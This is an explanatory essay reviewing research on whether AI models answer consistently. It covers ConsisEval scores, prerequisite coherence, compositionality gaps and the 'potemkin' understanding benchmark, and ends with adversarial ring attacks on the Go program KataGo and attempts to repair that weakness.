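The last column is the *relative consistency score*, which is meant to show how consistent a model is for its level of ability. It places CS between two bounds. The lower bound is the model's average on the easy questions, here 0.7, because that is what CS would be if success on the hard questions had no connection with success on the easy ones. For the upper bound, Yang and colleagues imagine a model that finds every easy question easier than its partner by the same margin. The average margin here is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the imagined model has 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4 on the easy questions, and its CS is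 0.88. The formula is:

RCS = (CS − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

Z's score of −1 shows that the lower bound is not a true minimum. Yang and colleagues also derived strict bounds by matching a model's easy and hard probabilities in the best and worst possible orders, but found them too far apart to be useful.

RCS has a less obvious problem. Its formula reduces to the covariance of the easy and hard probabilities divided by the variance of the hard ones, which is the slope of the line that best fits the easy results plotted against the hard results. If a fourth model got every easy question right every time, its line would be flat. It would have a perfect CS of 1 and an RCS of 0, the same as Y, and its "upper bound" would be an impossible 1.18. A low RCS therefore doesn't indicate inconsistency in a model that hardly ever fails the easy questions.

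### Reading the ConsisEval results

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now history. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average CS, 92.2%. Some individual results (in per cent) show how to read the scores:

| Model and subject | Hard questions | Easy questions | CS | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 92.8 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming | 80.8 | 85.5 | 88.1 | 34.8 |
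| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 74.4 | 84.2 | 91.8 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, mathematics | 93.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 0.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B, mathematics | 5.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 76.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo's CS of 96.8% in mathematics was high mostly because the model got 96.2% of the easy questions right overall. Knowing that it had solved the harder version of a question therefore improves our prediction for the easy one by only 0.6 points. Claude 3 Opus came close to the flat line described above. By RCS it was far less consistent than Baichuan2, even though Baichuan2 failed half of the easy questions whose harder versions it had solved.

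The failure rate, 100% minus CS, is more informative. For GPT-4 Turbo it was 3.2% in mathematics and 11.9% in programming. The mathematics figure is close to the 2% used in the earlier calculation for a solver who has the concept. Yang and colleagues say that people would score 100% if they were never careless, but didn't test any people.

Every model's CS was higher than its accuracy on the easy questions. A likely explanation is that the questions in a pair share a story, so a model that misreads the story about John's houses will probably fail both. Yang and colleagues take the result to suggest that answering the hard question correctly helps with the easy one, but it can't have helped directly, because the model answered the two questions separately.

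GPT-4's mistakes on the easy questions were also mostly ordinary. In the cases Yang and colleagues describe, it used a number for the wrong day, confused the cost of travel with the cost of tickets, started counting from day 1 instead of day 0, and made an error in solving an equation. In another case, it reached the right answer but then performed a further step with information the question didn't need. That question breaks the rule that the easy version shouldn't require any skill that the hard version doesn't. If the hard version uses all the numbers given and the easy version doesn't, only the easy one tests whether the solver can ignore a number.

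Memorised answers also distort CS. A model that saw the easy questions in training gets a higher CS. OpenAI reported that about a quarter of the programming collection used here had contaminated GPT-4's training data, so the scores may be too high. Memorising the answers to hard questions usually lowers CS, because those pairs then carry more weight in the score while the model's results on their easy questions stay the same. This drop is intended, since CS should be lower for a solver like Peter, who knows 47 + 38 by heart but not 7 + 8.

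Yang and colleagues also found that training can change a model's consistency score. They trained Llama 3 8B further on 2,500 school mathematics problems and varied the proportion of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems produced higher consistency than hard problems alone.

### A measurement from 2026

Each pair in ConsisEval consists of closely related questions. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) tested the wider claim that success on an advanced topic should come with success on the topics it builds on. It used 4,118 mathematics questions and the records of 18,066 students who had worked on them. GPT-4.1 mini labelled each question with concepts from New York State's mathematics standards, which also list the prerequisites of each concept.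 Question A counts as a prerequisite of question B if every concept in A is a prerequisite of some concept in B. On average, a question had about 16 prerequisite questions.

For every question that a solver got right, the researchers worked out what share of its prerequisites the solver also got right. The table gives the average of these shares and the percentage of correct answers for which the solver got every prerequisite right:

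| Solver | Accuracy | Average share of prerequisites right | All prerequisites right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 83.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 48.2% |
| Students | 79.6% | 94.2% | 72.7% |

If a solver's right answers were scattered over the questions at random, the average share would equal its accuracy. For these three models the two are nearly equal, so a right answer on the later topic is almost no evidence about the earlier ones, whereas for the students it is strong evidence. This seems to strongly support the critics of AI, and it comes from fairly recent models, though the eight available to Cui and colleagues don't include the strongest ones of autumn 2026.

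Poor labelling probably doesn't explain the gap between students and models. The researchers checked 400 questions by hand and found that GPT-4.1 mini had labelled 317 correctly. On those 317 alone, the students got all the prerequisites right for 81.6% of their correct answers, compared with 55.7% for the best model. Wrong labels would also blur the students' results, which still show a clear pattern.

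The students may have had other advantages. Each attempted only some of the questions, presumably in course order, so they may seldom have met an advanced question before learning its prerequisites. The percentage with all prerequisites right also depends heavily on the number of prerequisites. A solver that gets each one right 85% of the time, independently, has a 44% chance of getting all five right and a 7% chance of getting all sixteen right. If the researchers counted only the prerequisites that a student had attempted, the last column favours the students. Mixing strong and weak students can also raise the average share, because the strong ones supply more of the correct answers to advanced questions, but this would add only one or two percentage points with the accuracies that Cui and colleagues report for three groups of students (64%, 80% and 89%).

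These prerequisites are also looser than ConsisEval's. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a tricky puzzle about fractions can be harder than a routine question on a later topic. A model that fails the puzzle may still know everything about fractions that the later question requires.

Cui and colleagues next tested an idea implicit in Guttman's ladder, that a stronger solver should be able to do everything a weaker one can. They measured how much of what the weaker solver got right the stronger one also got right, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.38. GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered about 91% of the questions Claude got right, when chance alone would have given 85%. The overlap between groups of students was nearly complete, but this comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers treated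 a group as knowing a question if its average accuracy on that question was above 50%. This hides individual students' slips, while each model's slips still counted against it.

In a third test, Cui and colleagues showed models three worked examples before each question. When the examples were prerequisite questions, the accuracy of three Qwen models rose or fell by less than one percentage point. Examples that tested the same skill or had similar content helped more. The researchers conclude that models match patterns and don't draw on prerequisites. The evidence for this is weak, because a model that can already answer the prerequisite questions has little to gain from seeing examples of them.

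### From the parts to the whole

Researchers also test the reverse, whether a solver who can do all the parts can do the whole. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named one version of this measure the *compositionality gap*. It is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose parts it answers correctly. A model might know that Bob Marley was born in Jamaica and that Jamaica uses the Jamaican dollar, but fail to say which currency Marley's country of birth uses. For the GPT-3 models of that time, the gap was about 40%, and it didn't shrink as the models got larger. It narrowed when the model wrote out and answered the smaller questions first.

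A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that a model tries 100 combined questions and also all their parts:

| | All parts right | Some part wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole right | 45 | 5 |
| Whole wrong | 35 | 15 |

Of the 50 combined questions the model gets right, it also gets all the parts right for 45, or 90%. But of the 80 combined questions for which it gets all the parts right, it gets 35 wrong, so the compositionality gap is 44%.

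The 35 cases are much less puzzling than the 5. A longer task has more steps that can go wrong, and someone who understands every part may still lose track of an intermediate result or fail to see how the parts fit together. A compositionality gap can therefore show that a solver has trouble combining what it knows, but not that its knowledge of the parts is superficial. The 5 cases, which are the hard-to-easy inconsistencies, suggest that the solver either solved the whole task some other way or slipped on a part.

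A model can fail at a long task simply because it sometimes fails at the individual steps. If it solves one kind of problem 90% of the time and another kind 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, we should expect it to solve one of each in a row 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. In 2024, Arian Hosseini and colleagues used this product as a baseline. They chained pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second, and compared each model's accuracy on the chains with the product of its separate accuracies. If the model in our example solved only 60% of the chains, ordinary errors would not explain the 12-point gap between 72% and 60%. Most of the models they tested scored below the product, and smaller and cheaper models tended to fall further below it.

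In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into sets of logical statements about the options, such as "option I or option II is correct" or "option III is not correct". Anyone who knows which single option is correct can judge every statement. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, lost between 31% and 56% in accuracy. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, accuracy fell from 89.84% to 42.86%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a gap in the models' ability to reason about combinations, and report that human test-takers did not share this gap. But the drop could also come from errors on single statements, because each set gives a model several chances to fail. If a question has four statements and the model must judge all of them correctly, 81% accuracy on each would bring the total down to 43%.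 Judging a simple "or" correctly only 81% of the time would still be poor for a model that knows the answer, but it would be a weakness on single statements, not a separate difficulty with combining them.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Final Exam*, examined the parts of much longer problems. Their benchmark has 449 university homework and exam problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.69% of them. To find out why models fail, they divided the instructors' solutions into steps, each with a question and an answer that annotators had checked. For each step of the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, they gave it the original problem, all the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the question for the current step.

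Gemini 3 Flash typically got 80% to 90% of these single steps right, and Gao and colleagues conclude that many failures don't come from an inability to carry out individual steps. But the solutions to the text problems it failed averaged about 11 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 11 right is about 9% at 80% accuracy per step and about 31% at 90%. Errors on single steps could therefore account for most of the failures, even if the model had no trouble combining the steps. The researchers didn't compare their results with such a baseline.

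Gao and colleagues also gave the model hints before asking for the final answer. Hints that contained only the questions for intermediate steps helped much less than hints that also contained the answers. A single step with its answer could help almost as much as a long series of step questions without answers, and it helped most when the step came near the middle of the solution. They infer that the model has less trouble planning a solution than reaching correct intermediate results and retaining them. That is a reasonable reading, although the answer to a middle step also completes part of the solution for the model. For instance, a model that is given the correct speed of a block after a collision no longer needs to use conservation of momentum to find it, so its correct final answer can't show whether it would have applied the principle correctly.

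## Can a model define a concept correctly and still fail to use it?

ConsisEval pairs an easy question with a harder version of it, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues compared a model's definition of a concept with its use of that concept. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Then they gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of its third line. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that the words don't rhyme.

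GPT-4o apparently had the knowledge it needed to complete the poem but didn't use it. "Soft" half-rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the neighbouring lines influenced its answer more than the rule did.

A model's failure to use a concept it can define matters because we normally take a good definition as evidence that the speaker can also apply the concept. A summary for general readers describes such failures as failures on simpler tasks, but completing a poem isn't a prerequisite for defining a rhyme scheme, and many people would find it harder.

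### Keystone sets and potemkins

The researchers' framework sets out when a short exam can justify that inference. It treats a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because it sorts poems, whereas "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function, f, that classifies each relevant piece of text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F<sub>h</sub> contains all the interpretations that people can have, and every member except f\* is a human misunderstanding.

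No examiner can compare f with f\* on every possible text, so Mancoridis and colleagues rely on human misunderstandings being few and predictable. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get all their haikus wrong in the same way. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in F<sub>h</sub> that agrees with f\* on all of them must be f\*.

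Suppose that people interpret "haiku" in only four ways, and an examiner can ask about three poems:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-9-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | not a haiku | haiku | not a haiku |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | haiku | not a haiku | haiku |
| Any three lines | haiku | haiku | haiku |

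No single question identifies who has the correct interpretation, but the first and last poems together form a keystone set, because only someone with the correct interpretation will accept the 5-7-5 poem and reject the 4-9-4 one. Suppose a model answers both questions correctly but also accepts the 5-8-5 poem. That mistake is a *potemkin*, named after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

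If F<sub>l</sub> and F<sub>h</sub> are the sets of interpretations that language models and people can have, the requirement that models misunderstand concepts as people do becomes F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>. This is stronger than necessary, because it is enough that people can have every misunderstanding a model can have. Without some such condition, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample, but we can't assume that it will also do well when it has to use the concept in other ways.

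Whether a set of questions is a keystone set is an empirical question about what people believe. Some people surely think that the middle line of a haiku can have seven or eight syllables. If we add them to the haiku table, the first and last poems are no longer a keystone set, and the model's mistake is one that people also make. The framework also doesn't allow for slips, because each solver has one fixed answer for each text. A poet who passes the keystone questions but miscounts the syllables in one poem would, strictly speaking, have a wrong interpretation.

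### The benchmark and its results

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone and tested 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as analogy, 9 concepts from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models each defined all 32, and the researchers, who graded the definitions themselves, judged 94.2% of them correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

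- **Classifying:** The model judges whether an example is an instance of the concept. For each literary and game-theory concept there were ten examples, five of them genuine. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the game-theory ones. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
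- **Generating:** The model writes an example that meets extra conditions. For instance, it might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one. In one task, it fills in the missing part of a haiku.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing on the yes-or-no classifying task gives wrong answers half the time, so the researchers doubled the classifying rate so that guessing would score 1. They didn't double the other two rates, because guessing wouldn't produce a correct haiku half the time.

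| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Doubling makes classifying look like the models' weakest task, although it was the one on which they made the fewest mistakes. (The version in the conference proceedings gives the classifying rate as 0.44 in one table and 0.55 in another. The seven models' rates average 0.55, so 0.44 is probably a misprint.)

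The blogger who replied to the study halved all three rates and concluded that the models were wrong 28%, 20% and 20% of the time. Halving is correct for classifying but not for generating or editing, as the standard errors confirm. GPT-4o's failure rate for generating game-theory examples was 0.78, with a standard error of 0.14, as expected if it failed on seven of the nine concepts. If 0.78 were double the actual failure rate, the standard error would be more than twice as large.

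The published results also give a rate for each subject. The following table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the subject in which the models did best at classifying and worst at generating, and the reverse was true for the biases. If the models failed because they lacked the concepts, we might expect the subject with the most errors on one task to have the most on the others too. The mismatch suggests that much of the failure rate comes from the particular questions.

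### How hard were the tasks?

In one of the game-theory tasks, the model has to invent a game with a particular *mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, players choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, and no player can do better by changing their own probabilities. For example, the model may need a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with probability 0.3 in equilibrium. This probability depends on Player 2's payoffs, which must leave Player 2 with no reason to prefer one action over the other. Player 2's first action could have a payoff of 8 if Player 1 takes Action 1 and 2 otherwise, and the second could have payoffs of 1 and 5. The average payoff is then 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 for the first action and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 for the second, so Player 2 has no reason to prefer either. The model must also find suitable payoffs for Player 1.

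A student could know exactly what a mixed-strategy equilibrium is and still fail to construct a game that meets given requirements. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but misclassified only 18% of the game-theory examples. It probably had more trouble constructing games than understanding the concepts.

The Reddit posts raise the opposite problem, because the right answer isn't always clear. Three psychologists judged each post, and the researchers used the majority's answer. In one post, a 19-year-old man writes that his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone, and that he keeps thinking he isn't good enough for her. The psychologists had to decide whether he shows *naive cynicism*, the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives while seeing oneself as objective. Competent psychologists could easily disagree about this case. If the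 majority's answer were wrong 15% of the time, even a model with perfect judgment would have a potemkin rate of 0.30.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the psychologists' labels 31% of the time. But it also had to write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third, and add a line to a post to introduce or remove a bias. On these tasks, psychologists accepted its answer for every concept it had defined correctly. Claude could choose clear cases when writing, so it may still have been unsure about borderline ones. Even so, it is unlikely to have learned only to recite the definitions.

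The strongest evidence for the researchers' claim is that the models misclassified 27% of the literary examples and 21% of the game-theory examples. These tasks don't require models to construct anything, and the right answers are less open to dispute. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, misclassified 9% of the game-theory examples, compared with 24% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that answers without long reasoning. This fits Demski's suggestion that models fail because they answer too quickly. But R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 36% for V3, so reasoning didn't reduce errors on every task.

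These results don't show whether the models did worse than people, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people who could define the concepts. They address the concern that people might fail too by presenting selected mistakes that they think someone who understands the concept would not make. Some of these are convincing. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

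Another of the selected mistakes, involving the anapest, is less convincing. An anapest is a unit of verse with two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one, as in "understand". The model had to add something to "Further" to make an anapest, and it offered "than before". The result has too many syllables, but "further" begins with a stressed syllable, so it is unclear what the right answer would have been.

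Selected examples can't show how often people fail. The blogger guessed that people would do better than the models, which seems likely, but the size of the difference matters. The results would be striking if people who can define the concepts were wrong 5% of the time, but if they were wrong 25% of the time, most of the supposed potemkins would be ordinary errors on difficult or disputed questions.

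### Is a definition a good keystone?

If the blogger is right about students who memorise definitions, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be failing in a way people also do. Definitions are probably an even poorer test for language models, which have seen many of them in training. The proceedings version's own haiku example sets a higher standard for people, since the person both defines a haiku and gives a few examples.

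Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and simulated longer exams. They added up to four classification questions to the definition and checked whether models that answered all of these correctly could then answer ten more. The success rate rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions. They call this gain modest and conclude that the choice of keystone doesn't explain their results.

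But the rate more than doubled, and the test is strict if all ten answers must be right. A model that gets each question right 91% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, has about a 40% chance of getting all ten right. The simulation does show that a model can define a concept and answer four questions correctly, then miss at least one of the next ten. Without human results, we don't know whether the same is true of people.

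### Models that reject their own answers

Researchers had noticed models contradicting themselves before this study. In 2023, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues reported that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They called agreement between the two kinds of answer *generator-validator consistency* and found it in GPT-4 only 76% of the time. That year, Peter West and colleagues argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can match or outperform people at producing text and images while doing worse at answering questions about such material. They suggested that training teaches models to produce expert-looking work directly, whereas people usually have to understand a subject first.

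Inconsistency can also appear between a general statement and its special cases. A dentist is a person, so a system that finds it plausible for a person to breathe should find it plausible for a dentist to breathe. *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (2021) tested this in systems built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Its first author repeats the conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025), that systems based on language models make inconsistent judgments when the same event is described in more general or more specific terms. This finding concerns much older models than those of 2026.

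One remedy tried in the 2021 paper was to score each event by the higher of its own plausibility and that of its most plausible generalisation. "The dentist breathes" can then never score lower than "the person breathes". But "the penguin flies" can't score lower than "the bird flies" either, so guaranteeing consistency this way doesn't guarantee understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for contradictions to separate two explanations of potemkins. A model might interpret a concept wrongly but consistently, like the person who believes haikus are 5-8-5 and would accept their own 5-8-5 poem as one. Or it might have several conflicting interpretations instead of a single interpretation f. The researchers asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked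 each model whether the text it had written was an instance of the concept. *Incoherence* is the share of cases in which this answer disagreed with the original label, again doubled so that guessing scores 1.

The models' average incoherence was 0.22, meaning they contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. The researchers see this as evidence that potemkins arise from conflicting ideas of the same concept, as well as from mistaken ones.

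A rough calculation casts doubt on this for most of the models. On average, the models in the benchmark wrote a faulty example 40% of the time and misjudged an example 28% of the time. A model contradicts itself when it makes exactly one of these two errors. If the errors were independent, that would happen about 46% of the time (0.40 × 0.72 + 0.60 × 0.28), but the seven models contradicted themselves about 13% of the time.

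One likely reason is that the self-judging test set no extra conditions, so the models could choose textbook examples that were easy to write and judge. Some models may also have made the same mistake when writing and when judging, as someone who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern would. Neither explanation suggests that a typical model's ideas were in conflict.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more likely cases of incoherence. In game theory, Claude contradicted itself on 52% of its own examples, no better than chance, but misjudged only 21% of those written by economics students. It is unclear why it did so much worse on its own examples.

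### The automated test

The benchmark required a lot of human grading, so Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test in which models do most of the grading. Whenever a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, the exam collection mentioned earlier, it had to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and then grade its answers in separate queries. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into an answer and then grade the altered version. A grade counted as a failure if the model rejected its original answer or accepted the altered one. The researchers then multiplied the failure rate by two, as before.

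The average score was 0.62, so about 31% of the grades were failures. The table compares these scores with incoherence:

| Model | Incoherence | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
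| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Both tests measure whether a model is consistent, but Claude, which did best on the automated test, was the second most incoherent on the other. The rank correlation between the columns is about −0.3. With only nine models, this could easily be chance, but we would expect a clearly positive correlation if both tests measured the same weakness.

The contrast is largest for o3-mini, and the altered answers could explain it. Suppose that half the answers are altered, and that o3-mini always accepts its original answers but notices only one in three of the errors it inserted. It would then grade a third of all answers wrongly and score 0.67, almost exactly its actual result. The incoherence test mostly requires a model to recognise a clear example, whereas the automated test also requires it to proofread. We can't check this explanation because the published scores combine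 original and altered answers.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the automated score as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. The test misses cases where the model misunderstands the concept but accepts its own wrong answer.

This argument doesn't apply to the altered answers. When a model accepts one, it may have overlooked a small error, or the alteration may have left the answer correct. The researchers asked for errors that anyone who knows the concept would recognise, but the same model had to produce them and may have failed.

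Even for the original answers, the score isn't a lower bound on how often the model answers wrongly. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 15% of the time and a wrong grade 15% of the time, independently. It will reject its own answer about 26% of the time, because an error in either the answer or the grade can lead to a rejection. Its score after doubling would be 0.51, although 85% of its answers were right. The instructions make an overestimate more likely by telling the model to accept an answer only if it is "completely correct", including the reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a right answer because of a clumsy explanation.

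In the paper's own example, a model misjudges a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins. This is correct because the father and mother are second cousins, but Claude marked the answer wrong when grading it.

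Mancoridis and colleagues hold that a judge who understood the concept would have graded the answer correctly. But Claude had just worked out the relationship correctly, so it may only have miscounted a generation the second time. One could check by asking it to grade several similar answers and seeing whether it repeats the mistake. The automated test doesn't distinguish a single miscount from a lasting confusion about cousins.

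All nine models in these tables date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little from their scores about the models of autumn 2026. The benchmark data is public, so repeating the tests on newer models is fairly easy. It would be at least as useful to give the same questions to people who can define the concepts, and to report original and altered answers separately.

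## Where have strong AI systems failed at something simpler than what they do well?

The best-documented case is in the board game Go. A computer program beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016. Later programs were much stronger than any person, yet they lost to opponents who set a trap that a weak human player could have escaped.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, and stones never move once placed. MIT's *Go basics* (2019) defines a chain as stones of one colour connected by grid lines, and its *liberties* as the empty points next to it along those lines. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the whole chain and removes it from the board. Cohen explains in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that a group surrounding two separate empty regions is permanently safe, because the opponent can place only one stone at a time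 and so can't fill both.

Course notes from the University of Alberta define a chain in Go as a set of stones of one colour with a path of that colour between any two of them. A chain can therefore be a straight line, a branching shape or a ring, and the same rule of capture applies to each.

### The ring trick

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that looks ahead from the current position. Search is usually measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

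The researchers trained a second program by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo over and over. The new program could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The resulting program, which used 600 visits per move, had these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's losses | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
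| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure is based on only 50 games, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. But even a much lower figure would be remarkable, because ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The winning program isn't good at Go. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a novice on the research team beat it convincingly. The program wins with one trick, which the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes step by step. The attacker builds a small group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one by one, while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or two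 before it loses the ring.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it from the program's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Marcus's essay *David beats Go-liath* reports that he beat a top program in 14 games out of 15. The project's main page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that an amateur can copy the strategy, but Pelrine is a strong amateur, whom Marcus puts at about the level of an international master in chess.

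Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the program that beats KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to novices shouldn't win any games against superhuman programs.

### Did KataGo lack the concept of a connected group?

Marcus takes the result as a reminder that deep learning does not guarantee conceptual depth. The essay's author had been certain that Go programs would learn about liberties and safe groups thoroughly, because Go has so few concepts. The author concluded that KataGo had instead learned something similar that worked in training but failed under attack.

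KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested how this could happen in a comment on the essay. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one step per layer. It could count a chain's liberties by having each stone's position add its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum along. In a row of stones with six liberties, the count reaches 6 at the far end. A ring has no end, so the count may keep going round and reach 12 or 18. KataGo would then treat a ring that is close to capture as safe.

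Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo usually judged the position correctly again. He also estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training rarely rewarded learning a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

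Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a *transformer*, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. It played at about the level of top professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to a version of the ring attack retrained against it. Passing information from neighbour to neighbour is therefore not the only cause of the weakness. The rarity of rings is still a plausible cause. Go programs learn by playing against themselves, and the researchers suspect that an opponent with the same blind spot seldom exposes it.

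If Wu is right about the counting, KataGo is more like a pupil with a faulty rule than like Peter, who memorised his sums. Its method works for nearly every chain, including many it has never seen. But the method is not a structured concept of a connected group, because such a concept would also cover rings.

Judging whether a large ring is safe is not a true prerequisite for playing Go well, however. KataGo has to judge whether chains are safe, but they rarely form a large ring, and it could beat every professional in the world without ever judging one. It therefore failed to extend what it knows to an unfamiliar case. The failure is striking because people find the new case no harder than the old ones.

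The comparison with people is also uneven in two ways. Nobody can play thousands of training games against a fixed copy of a professional to find that person's blind spots, and such a search might well find a few. But a professional who lost a ring of stones to this trick would surely watch for it in the next game. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the trick keeps working.

### Attempts at repair

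In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working. By May 2023 it had won none of 50 games against a new network that used very little search. Then Wang and colleagues trained their program further against the improved networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

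Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with two repairs of their own. One was the transformer, and the other was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The table shows how well newly trained ring attacks did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

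| Defence | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| More ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Positions from later attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rates don't form a trend, because the attackers differed in how long they trained. They do show that each defence worked far better against the attacks it had trained on than against new ones. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker. The next attacker then changed the size of the ring, its location or the stones inside it. To people, these changes are subtle and don't make the ring harder to defend. If training had taught KataGo a general rule about rings, they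 shouldn't have affected its play much.

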